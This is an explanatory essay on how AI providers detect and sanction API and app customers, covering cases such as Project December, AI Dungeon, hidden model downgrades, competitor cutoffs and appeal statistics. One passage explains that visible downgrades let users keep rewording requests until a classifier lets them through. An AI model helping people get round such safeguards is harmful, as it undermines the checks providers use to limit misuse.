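An innocent explanation for a spike in usage doesn't always settle a provider's concerns, because popularity also draws attention to what an app does. Daily Dot reported on a man whose customised version of ChatGPT answered questions about the Jeffrey Epstein court files. After it went viral, OpenAI told him it had flagged some of the requests, and the chatbot was soon gone. He was a ChatGPT user, but something similar happened to an API customer in 2021.

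### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, launched Project December in 2020. Users could chat with ready-made characters that ran on GPT-3, such as a friendly companion called Samantha, or make their own by writing a short description and a sample line. That autumn, Joshua Barbeau made one that imitated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier.

The San Francisco Chronicle published Barbeau's story on 23 July 2021, according to Nieman Storyboard, a site about journalism. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) dates it a year earlier, which must be a mistake. Rohrer said on the CodeNewbie podcast that the story came out nine months after he first told the reporter about Barbeau's chats.

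The article made the project popular, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the article, OpenAI raised concerns about users training racist or overtly sexual chatbots. In an email, it acknowledged that people had found value in the project but said the project broke its usage guidelines in many ways. It also offered to help Rohrer comply, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*. OpenAI required Rohrer to stop users from making their own characters, filter sensitive topics, and monitor conversations for toxic language.

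Rohrer refused. He told CodeNewbie that recording and flagging conversations would grossly violate his users' privacy. He argued that they were consenting adults, and that only GPT-3, the system OpenAI was worried about, understood language well enough to judge which text was safe. By his account, OpenAI feared that a chatbot might encourage a depressed person to commit suicide or tell someone how to vote. He agreed that encouraging suicide would be horrible but found it hard to believe that OpenAI was really worried about a chatbot telling people how to vote.

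On 1 September Rohrer posted that OpenAI had sent him Samantha's "death sentence", according to Gadgets 360 (2021). In a chat he published, he told the character that it would be shut down at ten the next morning. The Algorithmic Bridge gives 11 September as the shutdown date, perhaps because Rohrer posted that day that OpenAI was searching prompts for "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts. Rohrer is the only source for the claim about the searches and closures. Futurism reports that Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before Rohrer shut it down himself.

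OpenAI did not respond to The Register, which first reported the shutdown, so its side is known mainly from its emails and Rohrer's retelling. It seems to have handled the exchange fairly, since it explained its objections, offered a way to comply and gave Rohrer about a month before cutting him off. Rohrer also didn't want to know what his users were doing, so he couldn't say how many of their characters were racist or sexual, and this made the project hard to defend with facts. But the first condition would have removed the feature that Barbeau had used, and none of these accounts mentions a user who came to harm.

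Rohrer had drawn OpenAI's attention by asking for more capacity, which a customer with something to hide would have had good reason to avoid. Until then, he said, the project had survived by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

### AI Dungeon

Earlier that year, OpenAI had made similar demands of a much larger customer, Latitude. The company ran AI Dungeon, a game in which players type what their character does and the model writes what happens next. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but had exempted Latitude, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In April 2021, OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found players generating sexual stories about children, and it asked Latitude to act immediately.

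In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude gives a different account of how this began. It says it had noticed such stories among those players published and had itself started the discussion with OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI's monitoring could also have found unpublished stories. Latitude then had to build its own filters very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which blocked even the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It believed OpenAI might shut it down if it did neither.

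Latitude admitted in a post quoted by VICE that it had rushed out a filter without telling players in advance. Some players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. The software also banned some players by mistake. Latitude says that its staff had to review players' stories by hand to stay within OpenAI's rules, and players objected to strangers reading their private fiction. One player had used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures created during four days in April, and found sexually explicit words in 31 percent of a sample of 188,000. Such words don't show whether a story involves children, so a filter that looked only for sexual language would have exposed a great deal of writing about adults.

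The model had also written some of the offending text itself. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude says it then found some in OpenAI's base model too. In an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, OpenAI's former head of product safety agrees that the AI sometimes started these scenes. OpenAI was therefore holding its customer responsible for text that OpenAI's own model had partly caused.

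The players' fears about privacy also proved reasonable. In May 2021 someone posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's developer traced the leak to a firm that OpenAI's data-labelling vendor was using.

In August Latitude stopped reviewing stories by hand and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. According to Techdirt, when OpenAI's filter flagged a player's input, the game would now send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Latitude later changed its main AI provider. Today, according to AI Dungeon, the game filters what the model writes, and nobody reviews unpublished single-player stories or punishes players for them.

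OpenAI had good reason to demand a quick end to sexual stories about children. A longer deadline would have given Latitude time to test its filter and warn its players, but more of those stories would have appeared in the meantime.

### How providers contact customers now

Providers mostly contact customers by email. After confirming abuse of its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API list an email to "understand your use case" as the first of four possible steps, before limits, suspension and closure. Google Cloud says its staff may ask Vertex AI customers for clarification.

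In its account warnings, OpenAI tells customers to change their usage by any deadline in the notice, or to request a review if they think the warning is wrong. Customers who request a review should describe the activity, give the dates of any suspected break-in and list what they have done to secure the account.

Users who get a suspicious-activity alert in ChatGPT have even less to explain. OpenAI calls these alerts cautionary and says they don't necessarily indicate wrongdoing. It advises users to change their password, turn on two-factor authentication and log out of all devices. They need to contact support only if the restrictions persist.

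When the concern is a single end user, OpenAI lets API customers route notices about that person's safety identifier to their own investigation or support team. The travel company could then match the identifier to a traveller and review the account. If it matched nobody, someone might be using the company's key to send requests from outside the app.

A large customer may have an account manager at the provider, who can phone the right engineer within minutes. Small customers rarely have one, and those who buy through a reseller may have to wait for the reseller to pass messages on. The South Korean company was still getting updates on its case through its reseller a month after the attack.

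### When the message fails

Spam filters can keep a provider's emails from reaching customers. OpenAI twice told applicants on its retired review form to look in their spam folders for its reply. The company's current page on warnings has separate instructions for people who have lost access without receiving an email.

A customer may also read a timely email too late. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* (2026), the developer of a public transport app in India wrote that Google had emailed him about suspicious activity on the day a thief used his key. He saw the message the next morning, after about $10,300 in charges. Another developer revoked a stolen key within minutes of a billing alert, but TechRadar reported that the alert lagged behind actual use and the charges had already reached $15,400.

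Other customers receive a message but no explanation of the accusation. According to PC Gamer, in September 2024 OpenAI emailed some ChatGPT users who had asked its new reasoning models about their reasoning, and told them to "halt this activity". In the quoted wording, OpenAI doesn't ask what they were trying to do. A developer in the forum thread *Gemini API* said that Google suspended him without saying which rule he had broken, then cited "egregious/multiple violations" when he appealed. Customers can't correct or admit a mistake without knowing what they are accused of.

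Sometimes nobody replies. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a customer whose key had stopped working said Google had promised an answer within two business days but had sent nothing after two weeks. These reports come from the customers themselves, and people who got a quick, helpful reply have less reason to post.

A customer's failure to reply is weak evidence of misuse, because innocent customers may never see the provider's question or may take it for a scam. Suppose 80 percent of misusers and 30 percent of innocent customers don't reply. Not replying then multiplies the odds of misuse by only 2.7. In the earlier example, 72 of the 172 customers flagged by both stages, or 42 percent, were misusers. Among those who didn't reply, the share would be about 66 percent, so a provider that banned all of them would be wrong about a third of the time.

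### The dilemma of notice

An innocent customer would rather answer a question than lose service without warning, but asking first also gives a guilty customer time to finish the misuse, move to another account or prepare a story. The provider can prevent some of this by pausing the account before it asks, but an innocent business then loses service while it waits for a decision.

Let p be the probability that the customer is misusing the model, H the harm a misuser does in an hour, and C what an hour's pause costs an innocent customer. If a pause would stop the harm, pausing first is better when

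p × H > (1 − p) × C

The length of the wait doesn't affect the comparison, because the harm from misuse and the loss from a pause both grow with it. About 5,000 of the 5,090 customers flagged by the first stage in the earlier example were innocent, so the hourly harm would have to be about 56 times the hourly loss from a pause (C) to justify pausing them all. For those flagged by both stages, 1.4 times would be enough. A narrower pause, such as blocking only a model the customer has never used before, lowers C. Similarly, when OpenAI suspects malicious cyber activity, it may temporarily limit access to certain models during a review.

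Pausing an account also alerts its owner. A provider that wants to trace a whole network may have to let the activity continue and monitor it without telling the customer, as Anthropic did with MiniMax.

Money-laundering law deals with part of this problem by forbidding banks to "tip off" a customer about a suspicious activity report, since the customer might then move the money or destroy records before investigators act. The ban doesn't stop the bank from asking what a payment was for. The bank may need to ask, because its duty to report can depend on whether it knows of a reasonable explanation.

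A model provider can ask a customer about unusual activity without revealing how it noticed. Telling a distiller that its accounts all use the same opening instruction would show it what to change, while asking about the purpose of the requests reveals much less. But honest customers also get the vaguer message, and they need the details to find a fault in their software. When the evidence suggests a stolen key, the provider has less reason to withhold details and can send the customer the times, models and network addresses involved.

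No provider appears to have published how often it asks customers to explain their usage before it takes action. Microsoft says that customers "typically" get a chance to explain. Google says only that it may contact them, and OpenAI says that it may tell people its reasons after it has taken action. Even a published rate would be of limited use without the share of customers whose answers changed the provider's decision.

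## Choosing between a warning, a restriction and a ban

The provider eventually has to decide what to do about the account, whether or not the customer replies. It can send a warning and wait, or take one of the measures below, listed from mildest to most severe for the customer.

| Measure | Whom it affects | How fast it works | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | The person waiting for it | At once | Ends with the check |
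| Blocked request | Whoever sent it | Before or during the answer | The sender can change the request and retry |
| Weaker model | One request, or the rest of a conversation | At once | Usually, by switching back |
| Lower rate limit | The whole account | At once | The provider can raise it again |
| Loss of one model | Usually the whole organisation | At once, or after a warning period | After a set time or a review |
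| Block on one end user | Whoever uses one safety identifier | From the next request | Not at OpenAI |
| Suspension | The customer and all its end users | At once | When it expires, or on appeal |
| Permanent ban | The same, sometimes across other services | At once | Only on appeal |

When OpenAI delays an answer, it runs additional checks before showing any of the text. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it, so a delay can stop a single dangerous answer. An innocent user loses only a little time, which makes a delay a sensible response to weak suspicion.

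A lower rate limit can't reliably stop a single dangerous request. If a provider limited a travel company that normally sends 20,000 requests a day to 10,000, half of its requests would fail, but one question about nerve agents could still get through. Rate limits are more useful against distillation and spam, where the harm grows with the volume.

Google says that, as a last resort for serious violations, it may close a customer's access to other Google services as well as the Gemini API. A company that keeps its email and documents with Google could lose access to those too.

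Providers don't always start with the mildest measure that would work. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that Google suspended paying subscribers (not API customers) who had connected its coding tool to outside software. Developers complained that the terms didn't explicitly forbid this and that a technical block or an error message would have been more appropriate. An error message would probably have ended the practice just as quickly, without taking away a service people had paid for.

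### OpenAI's two processes

Under the GPT-5 rule described earlier, an organisation that keeps reaching the high-risk thresholds usually has seven days after a warning email before it loses access to the model. OpenAI doesn't say how many high-risk requests trigger the warning, and its criteria may change.

A week is long enough for the travel company to read the email, find the traveller responsible and close that person's account. It also gives a dishonest customer another week of access, although OpenAI can stop individual requests in the meantime.

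For models that could seriously help attackers break into computer systems, OpenAI may revoke access before giving a warning when suspicious activity passes a threshold. The revocation is temporary, and a customer who needs access back "before the 7-day period ends" can contact support. The seven days are apparently the length of the penalty, whereas a GPT-5 customer gets seven days to fix the problem. Revoking access first makes sense when an agent could finish a break-in before anyone reads a warning email. However, an honest security researcher can lose a week's work, and OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research.

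Customers with zero data retention face an extra check under the cybersecurity rules. OpenAI may reject individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats these customers differently, but it can't go back to their prompts later, so it has to act while processing the request. These customers can also lose access altogether.

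Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. It can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing see the hold when they log in to Claude and can request a review.

### Blocking one end user

If the travel company sends no safety identifiers, one traveller who keeps asking for malware could cause the other 49,999 to lose the app. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, a customer that doesn't send identifiers may lose access for its whole organisation. If the customer does send them, OpenAI may instead revoke access for only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

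OpenAI blocks an end user's identifier when it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules. Later GPT-5 requests that carry the identifier return an error.

OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A block on the traveller is therefore permanent, even though it is the mildest measure for the company and the traveller has no contract with OpenAI. In practice, the company could undo the block by giving the traveller a new identifier. That would be reasonable if OpenAI had made a mistake, but it would defeat the block's purpose if the traveller had broken the rules. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

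The block is also only as precise as the codes developers send. OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, but a visitor who starts a new session may get a new code and escape the block. If a developer copies the sample user code from OpenAI's instructions and sends it for everybody, blocking one user would block them all.

Intermediaries can also pass identifiers on to model providers. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway to many providers' models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards each end user's identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, even when another cloud company hosts the OpenAI or Anthropic model. The model provider still doesn't know who the end users are, but it can tell them apart, which it can't do when an aggregator removes the identifiers.

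### When suspension is worth the risk

The comparison used for pauses in the previous section also works for suspensions. Here p is again the probability of misuse, but H is now all the harm that a suspension would avert if the customer is a misuser, and C is the whole cost of suspending an innocent customer. Solved for p, the comparison favours suspension when

p > C / (C + H)

If C is $50,000, the threshold is about 5 percent when H is $1 million and about 71 percent when H is $20,000. In the earlier example, 72 of the 172 customers flagged by both stages, or 42 percent, were misusers. If each misuser would do $1 million of harm, suspending all 172 customers prevents $72 million of harm and costs the 100 innocent customers $5 million. If each misuser would do $20,000 of harm, it prevents only $1.44 million of harm at the same cost. Of the flagged customers who also ignored the provider's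 questions, 66 percent were misusers, which is still below the 71 percent threshold.

H includes only harm the suspension prevents. If the customer can open another account the same afternoon, or get the same help from an open-weight model, H is small no matter how bad the plan is.

A temporary or partial restriction can be justified on weaker evidence than a suspension. For example, temporarily withdrawing one model might avert 90 percent of the harm and cost an innocent customer only 10 percent as much as a suspension. If the harm, H, is $20,000, this restriction averts $18,000 of it and costs an innocent customer $5,000, so it is better than doing nothing once p, the probability that the customer is guilty, passes 22 percent.

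The restriction also makes a full suspension harder to justify, because the suspension now has to be judged by what it adds to the restriction. Suspension would prevent another $2,000 of harm but cost an innocent customer another $45,000, so p would have to exceed 96 percent.

| Harm a suspension would avert (H) | Do nothing | Withdraw one model | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | p below 22% | 22% to 96% | above 96% |
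| $1 million | p below 0.6% | 0.6% to 31% | above 31% |

For the customers flagged by both stages, then, the provider should withdraw the model in the first case and suspend in the second.

The provider can also ask for an explanation and suspend only those who don't reply. As in the previous section, suppose that 80 percent of misusers and 30 percent of innocent customers don't reply, and that every reply is convincing, including the false ones. Let H be $100,000, and let D be the part of that harm that a misuser does while the provider waits. For a customer with p = 42 percent, the average costs are

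suspend now: 0.58 × 50,000 = $29,000

ask first: 0.42 × (0.8 × D + 0.2 × 100,000) + 0.58 × 0.3 × 50,000 = $17,100 + 0.336 × D

Asking first is better if D is less than about $35,000. If H were $1 million, the misusers who persuaded the provider not to suspend them would alone add $84,000 to the average cost of asking, so the provider should suspend first.

These results depend heavily on H, which is usually a guess. Suppose an analyst expects $20,000 of harm but sees a 1 percent chance of a $100 million disaster. The average harm is about $1.02 million, and the threshold for suspension falls from 71 percent to under 5 percent. If the analyst puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent instead, the threshold is 29 percent. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance in a case like this, so the threshold can look more precise than the guess it is based on.

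The provider also doesn't bear most of the costs. A wrongful suspension hurts the customer and its end users, while the provider may lose only $1,000 in fees. If it counts only those fees, its threshold for suspending over a $20,000 harm drops from 71 percent to about 5 percent, and it will suspend far too readily. Misuse often hurts people outside the provider, and ignoring harm to them makes the provider too slow to suspend. A provider that counts only $10,000 of a $1 million harm would wait until it was 83 percent sure of misuse.

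Following the formula strictly would also be unfair because it would allow some customers to be suspended on weaker evidence than others. A hobbyist might lose only $5,000 from a wrongful suspension, which puts the threshold for a $20,000 harm at 20 percent, compared with 71 percent for a company that would lose $50,000. The formula also treats each case separately, so it ignores how a known policy changes behaviour. Strict enforcement may deter misuse, but it may also discourage honest businesses from depending on the model.

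### Downgrades that customers can't see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it visibly restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology, which its apps passed to the weaker Opus 4.8. For requests about building the most advanced language models, it planned a restriction that would work without the customer's knowledge. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes the original system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's tests and safeguards. Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or slightly adjusting its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

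Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though deep in a 319-page document. It would not have told customers when the policy applied to their requests.

Anthropic restricted these requests partly because, according to its *System Card* (2026), it worries about speeding up other developers who might build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms also forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, but the developers it most wanted to stop were those most willing to break the terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also wanted, for national-security reasons, to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

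A commentary on the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives the best argument for hiding a downgrade from users. A visible downgrade shows people exactly which requests the classifier catches, so they can keep rewording a request until it gets through. To compensate, the provider has to restrict a much wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, than it would if the downgrade were hidden.

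The same commentary nevertheless concludes that the hidden method was worse. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could now suspect sabotage, so the measure would worry far more people than it affected. The commentary argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic uses customers' reports of wrongly blocked requests to improve its visible safeguards, but customers can't report a downgrade they don't know about.

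Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected that Anthropic was misleading its users and that the measure seemed meant more to protect the company's competitive position than to keep anyone safe. It asked why Anthropic didn't openly downgrade these requests too.

Anthropic agreed to do so on 10 June, the day after the release. It said that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, so rival developers still could not get Fable's help with flagged requests.

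API customers now get a refusal labelled with a category, such as cybersecurity, biology or the development of competing models, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Refusals that fit no named category come without an explanation. The API doesn't switch models unless the customer has set it to, and each response names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including search results and files. A harmless question could therefore fail the checks because of a web page the model had opened.

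Even an openly disclosed downgrade can be easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. In tests by Vals AI, Fable scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus answered the ones Fable refused, and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. A customer who hasn't set up the switch gets a result closer to the second.

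OpenAI had a similar gap with an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It rerouted some requests to a less capable model over cybersecurity concerns before all its apps could notify the user. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI promised these notices within days. It also planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on single requests, so that a customer's other work would not be affected.

### When the customer is a competitor

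The Fable dispute was partly about competition, and in 2025 Anthropic cut off two competitors more directly. The first was Windsurf, whose coding tool used models from several companies and competed with Claude Code. In June, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's access to three Claude models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Bloomberg had reported days earlier that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

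Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) quotes him as preferring customers who would "sustainably" work with Anthropic in future, and notes that nobody had confirmed the takeover. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and warned that such conduct would harm others in the industry.

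Neither report mentions an accusation of misuse. Windsurf's users could still use Claude in the tool if they supplied their own API keys, which suggests that Anthropic didn't consider the tool dangerous. Windsurf lost most of its supply of Claude over a purchase that OpenAI never completed. Its leaders went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another software firm.

On 1 August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, this time alleging a violation. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products, and it said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and responses to harmful requests. *Claude API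 Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's defence that this was industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. OpenAI also pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to its API.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company that tests a rival's model learns where its own model is unsafe and where it lags behind. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation but didn't clarify whether OpenAI would qualify.

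The decision rule shows why such conflicts matter. If a customer's misuse would do $20,000 of harm to the public, a provider needs to be 71 percent sure before it suspends the customer. If the provider also counts the $1 million it would gain by weakening a competitor, the threshold falls to under 5 percent, although the evidence is no stronger and the public is in no greater danger. A provider may have a good commercial reason to drop a customer, but it should give that reason openly. Kaplan did, so Windsurf at least knew that tighter safeguards wouldn't restore its access.

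### When a cloud company sells the model

Many businesses buy models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of from the company that made them. The cloud company then has the customer's contact details and decides on most sanctions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, looks for violations of both its own rules and the model maker's. AWS may email the customer for information, and may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

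For some models, AWS stores prompts and answers for abuse detection but doesn't share them with the model maker. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS may have people review the flagged traffic. In an older version of its page, AWS said it might give model makers anonymised statistics from its classifiers. Anthropic could learn from these statistics that some Bedrock traffic looked suspicious, but not which customers sent it. If a distiller divided its requests between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company would have only part of the evidence.

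A sanction by one company may not apply at another that offers the same model. After Anthropic cut Windsurf's direct supply of Claude, Windsurf still had some capacity through third-party providers, though not enough to meet demand.

Cloud companies can also cut off more than access to their AI models. If a customer doesn't deal with abuse of Google's models, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google Cloud may end the customer's access to other cloud services too. If the travel company kept its website and bookings there, it could lose its whole business over one traveller's requests.

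The cloud company's own software can block a customer without any complaint from the model maker. When one Azure customer's requests began to fail, Microsoft support explained that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the service. The customer could not restore it by changing settings and had to request a review. Support listed repeated requests and high-frequency calls among the possible triggers, and a legitimate app can produce both when good press brings a surge of users.

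## Mistaken suspensions and appeals

A customer suspended by mistake usually has to appeal to the company that suspended them. Anthropic publishes how many people appeal and how often it reverses the suspension. The table shows the figures from Anthropic (2026) and earlier editions of the same page, with two shares calculated from them. All figures combine consumer and API accounts.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
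|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. The success rate of appeals rose from 3.3 percent to about 11 percent, with 42,000 bans overturned from 398,000 appeals in the later period.

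### Why the success rate is not the error rate

The last row doesn't mean that 10.6 percent of Anthropic's bans were mistaken, because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't. Dividing 42,000 by 11.4 million gives 0.37 percent, but this isn't the share of mistaken bans either. It counts only the mistakes that someone appealed and a reviewer recognised:

overturned bans = mistaken bans × share of them appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

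If every innocent customer appealed and every such appeal succeeded, there were 42,000 mistaken bans. If only one in ten appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, there were 840,000, or 7.4 percent of all bans. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of innocent customers who appeal or the share of their appeals that succeed. The true number could also be below 42,000, since reviewers may wrongly grant appeals from guilty customers.

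Software probably opened many of the banned accounts in bulk, so they never had an honest user. If that was true of 10 million of the 11.4 million, the 42,000 overturned bans would be 3 percent of the remaining 1.4 million. A single operator can also accumulate hundreds of bans by replacing each account it loses.

Nobody can calculate the false-positive rate from these figures either, because that would require the number of innocent accounts.

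The pooled figures are almost useless for estimating how often API customers win their appeals. If API customers had filed 1,000 of the 398,000 appeals and won 400, their success rate would be 40 percent, but they would account for less than 1 percent of the overturned bans.

### What might explain the jump

Anthropic gives no reason for the rise in bans or in successful appeals. Its stated grounds for bans had already become broader before the jump. Anthropic (2025), which covered early 2025, mentioned only violations of its usage policy, while the next edition, Anthropic (2026), which covered late 2025, added the terms of service and the rule on supported regions. The expansion of Anthropic's detection and enforcement systems in August and September 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), came too late to affect the figures.

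The distillation networks discussed earlier are too small to explain 10 million extra bans. The largest that Anthropic has described ran just over 20,000 accounts at a time, so it would take about 500 networks of that size to produce that many.

A surge in other automated accounts could explain the increase in bans, but not the number of appeals. If nobody had appealed those bans, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5 percent of all bans. Appeals instead remained at 3.5 percent of bans, so the new bans must have hit many real people, unless operators of fake accounts have started to appeal in bulk. They could do so easily with a language model, but most of their appeals should fail, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled.

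This leaves two main explanations. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, perhaps through one faulty rule that affected thousands of accounts, or its reviewers may have become more generous or better at recognising mistakes. The half-year totals are consistent with both. Earlier success rates had varied only between 2.9 percent and 4.2 percent, the latter calculated from Anthropic's (2025) figures for late 2024, but they don't show which explanation is right. A breakdown of the overturned bans by month and by the rule that triggered them would help, since a faulty rule would produce a cluster of them.

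### OpenAI's mistake of 5 June 2026

One fault can suspend many innocent users at once. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI began investigating login problems that also affected its coding tool Codex. Less than two hours later, it announced that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts by mistake.

Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), an outside log of the company's status updates, shows how hard it was to find everyone affected. OpenAI first declared a full recovery at 16:09 UTC but was still finding more suspended users at 21:19. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began. The updates don't give the cause of the fault or the number of accounts affected.

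Some users believed that OpenAI had missed their accounts during the recovery. Kanon0917, a student, wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that OpenAI had banned their account at 17:53 UTC on 5 June, after the recovery was first announced and before more affected users were discovered. The student had lost access to paper outlines and experiment notes and had waited days for an answer. The timing is consistent with the fault, but OpenAI also bans people for valid reasons every day. Its staff moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public.

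Madbaron (2026) complained in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* of having appealed too soon. By this account, OpenAI restored the users who waited, but support couldn't reopen appeals it had already rejected. OpenAI's staff replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the fault and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. If the ban did come first, the fault didn't cause it.

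The staff also confirmed that support cannot override a final appeal decision or start a second review. A reviewer who rejects an appeal before the provider discovers a fault may be relying on data the fault corrupted. The provider should therefore reopen those appeals itself once it finds the fault.

Lifting a ban doesn't necessarily undo its effects. The customer in *Subscription cancelled after wrongful ban* got the account back on 6 July but lost a paid Pro subscription, which support said it could not restore manually.

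### A disabled Google account

On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. In *A Google account ban just went viral*, Sharma (2026) reports Noah's explanation that he lost the account while trying to complete an ID check, which Google's coding app, Antigravity, required before he could use its models.

Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It said that its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had caused the error, which had "nothing to do with AI usage". Both explanations could be true if something about the attempted ID check looked like a hijacking, but Google did not say what had triggered those systems.

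Another developer said Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income, and that his YouTube channel then lost its place in the programme that pays creators.

By 1 December Google had changed Antigravity's terms. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that users who break the new terms may lose access to Antigravity, but they can appeal and they keep the rest of their Google account. The old terms had put the user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" at risk, which left some developers worried about their email.

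The new terms would not have protected Noah, since according to Google he hadn't broken the old ones. They also don't cover the Gemini API. Google said it normally warns Gemini users who break its rules and then disables only that service, but for the API it reserves the right to close a customer's other services as a last resort.

The promised appeal may also be slow. In *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)* (2026), a user suspended in early March was still locked out in April after several appeals. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and direct contact with someone at Google DeepMind.

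### Russian passports and Claude

In October 2026, several Claude users reported that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport for an identity check. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia. The reports concerned users of the chatbot and Claude Code, not API customers.

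Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's published rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere, and companies controlled by owners from there. The rules don't mention citizenship, so a Russian in Auckland who works for a New Zealand firm should be eligible, unless Russians control the firm, but one who works remotely for a Moscow firm is not.

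The passports may have caused the bans, which came right after users uploaded them. Users said the bans affected Russians abroad who had no foreign residence permit, which suggests that Anthropic might treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives. But Anthropic sometimes asks for ID because it has already flagged an account, so these users may have been close to a ban for another reason, such as using a VPN. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although China is also unsupported. Russians who passed would have had little reason to post about it, and nobody has published how many did. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible, and Anthropic has not commented on the complaints.

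In a letter that the user in Georgia published, Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy and said a team had reviewed them. If the ban did come immediately after the upload, the team had little time to review anything, unless it had done so before the ID check. The letter also didn't name the rule he had broken, so a user in his position doesn't know whether to send proof of residence, a letter from an employer or an explanation of some conversation.

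### When a whole organisation loses access

Six months earlier, Anthropic had sent a notice with almost the same wording to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice, in which Anthropic again said its team had reviewed the signals. More than 60 employees lost access to Claude, along with their conversation histories and the connections they had built to other software.

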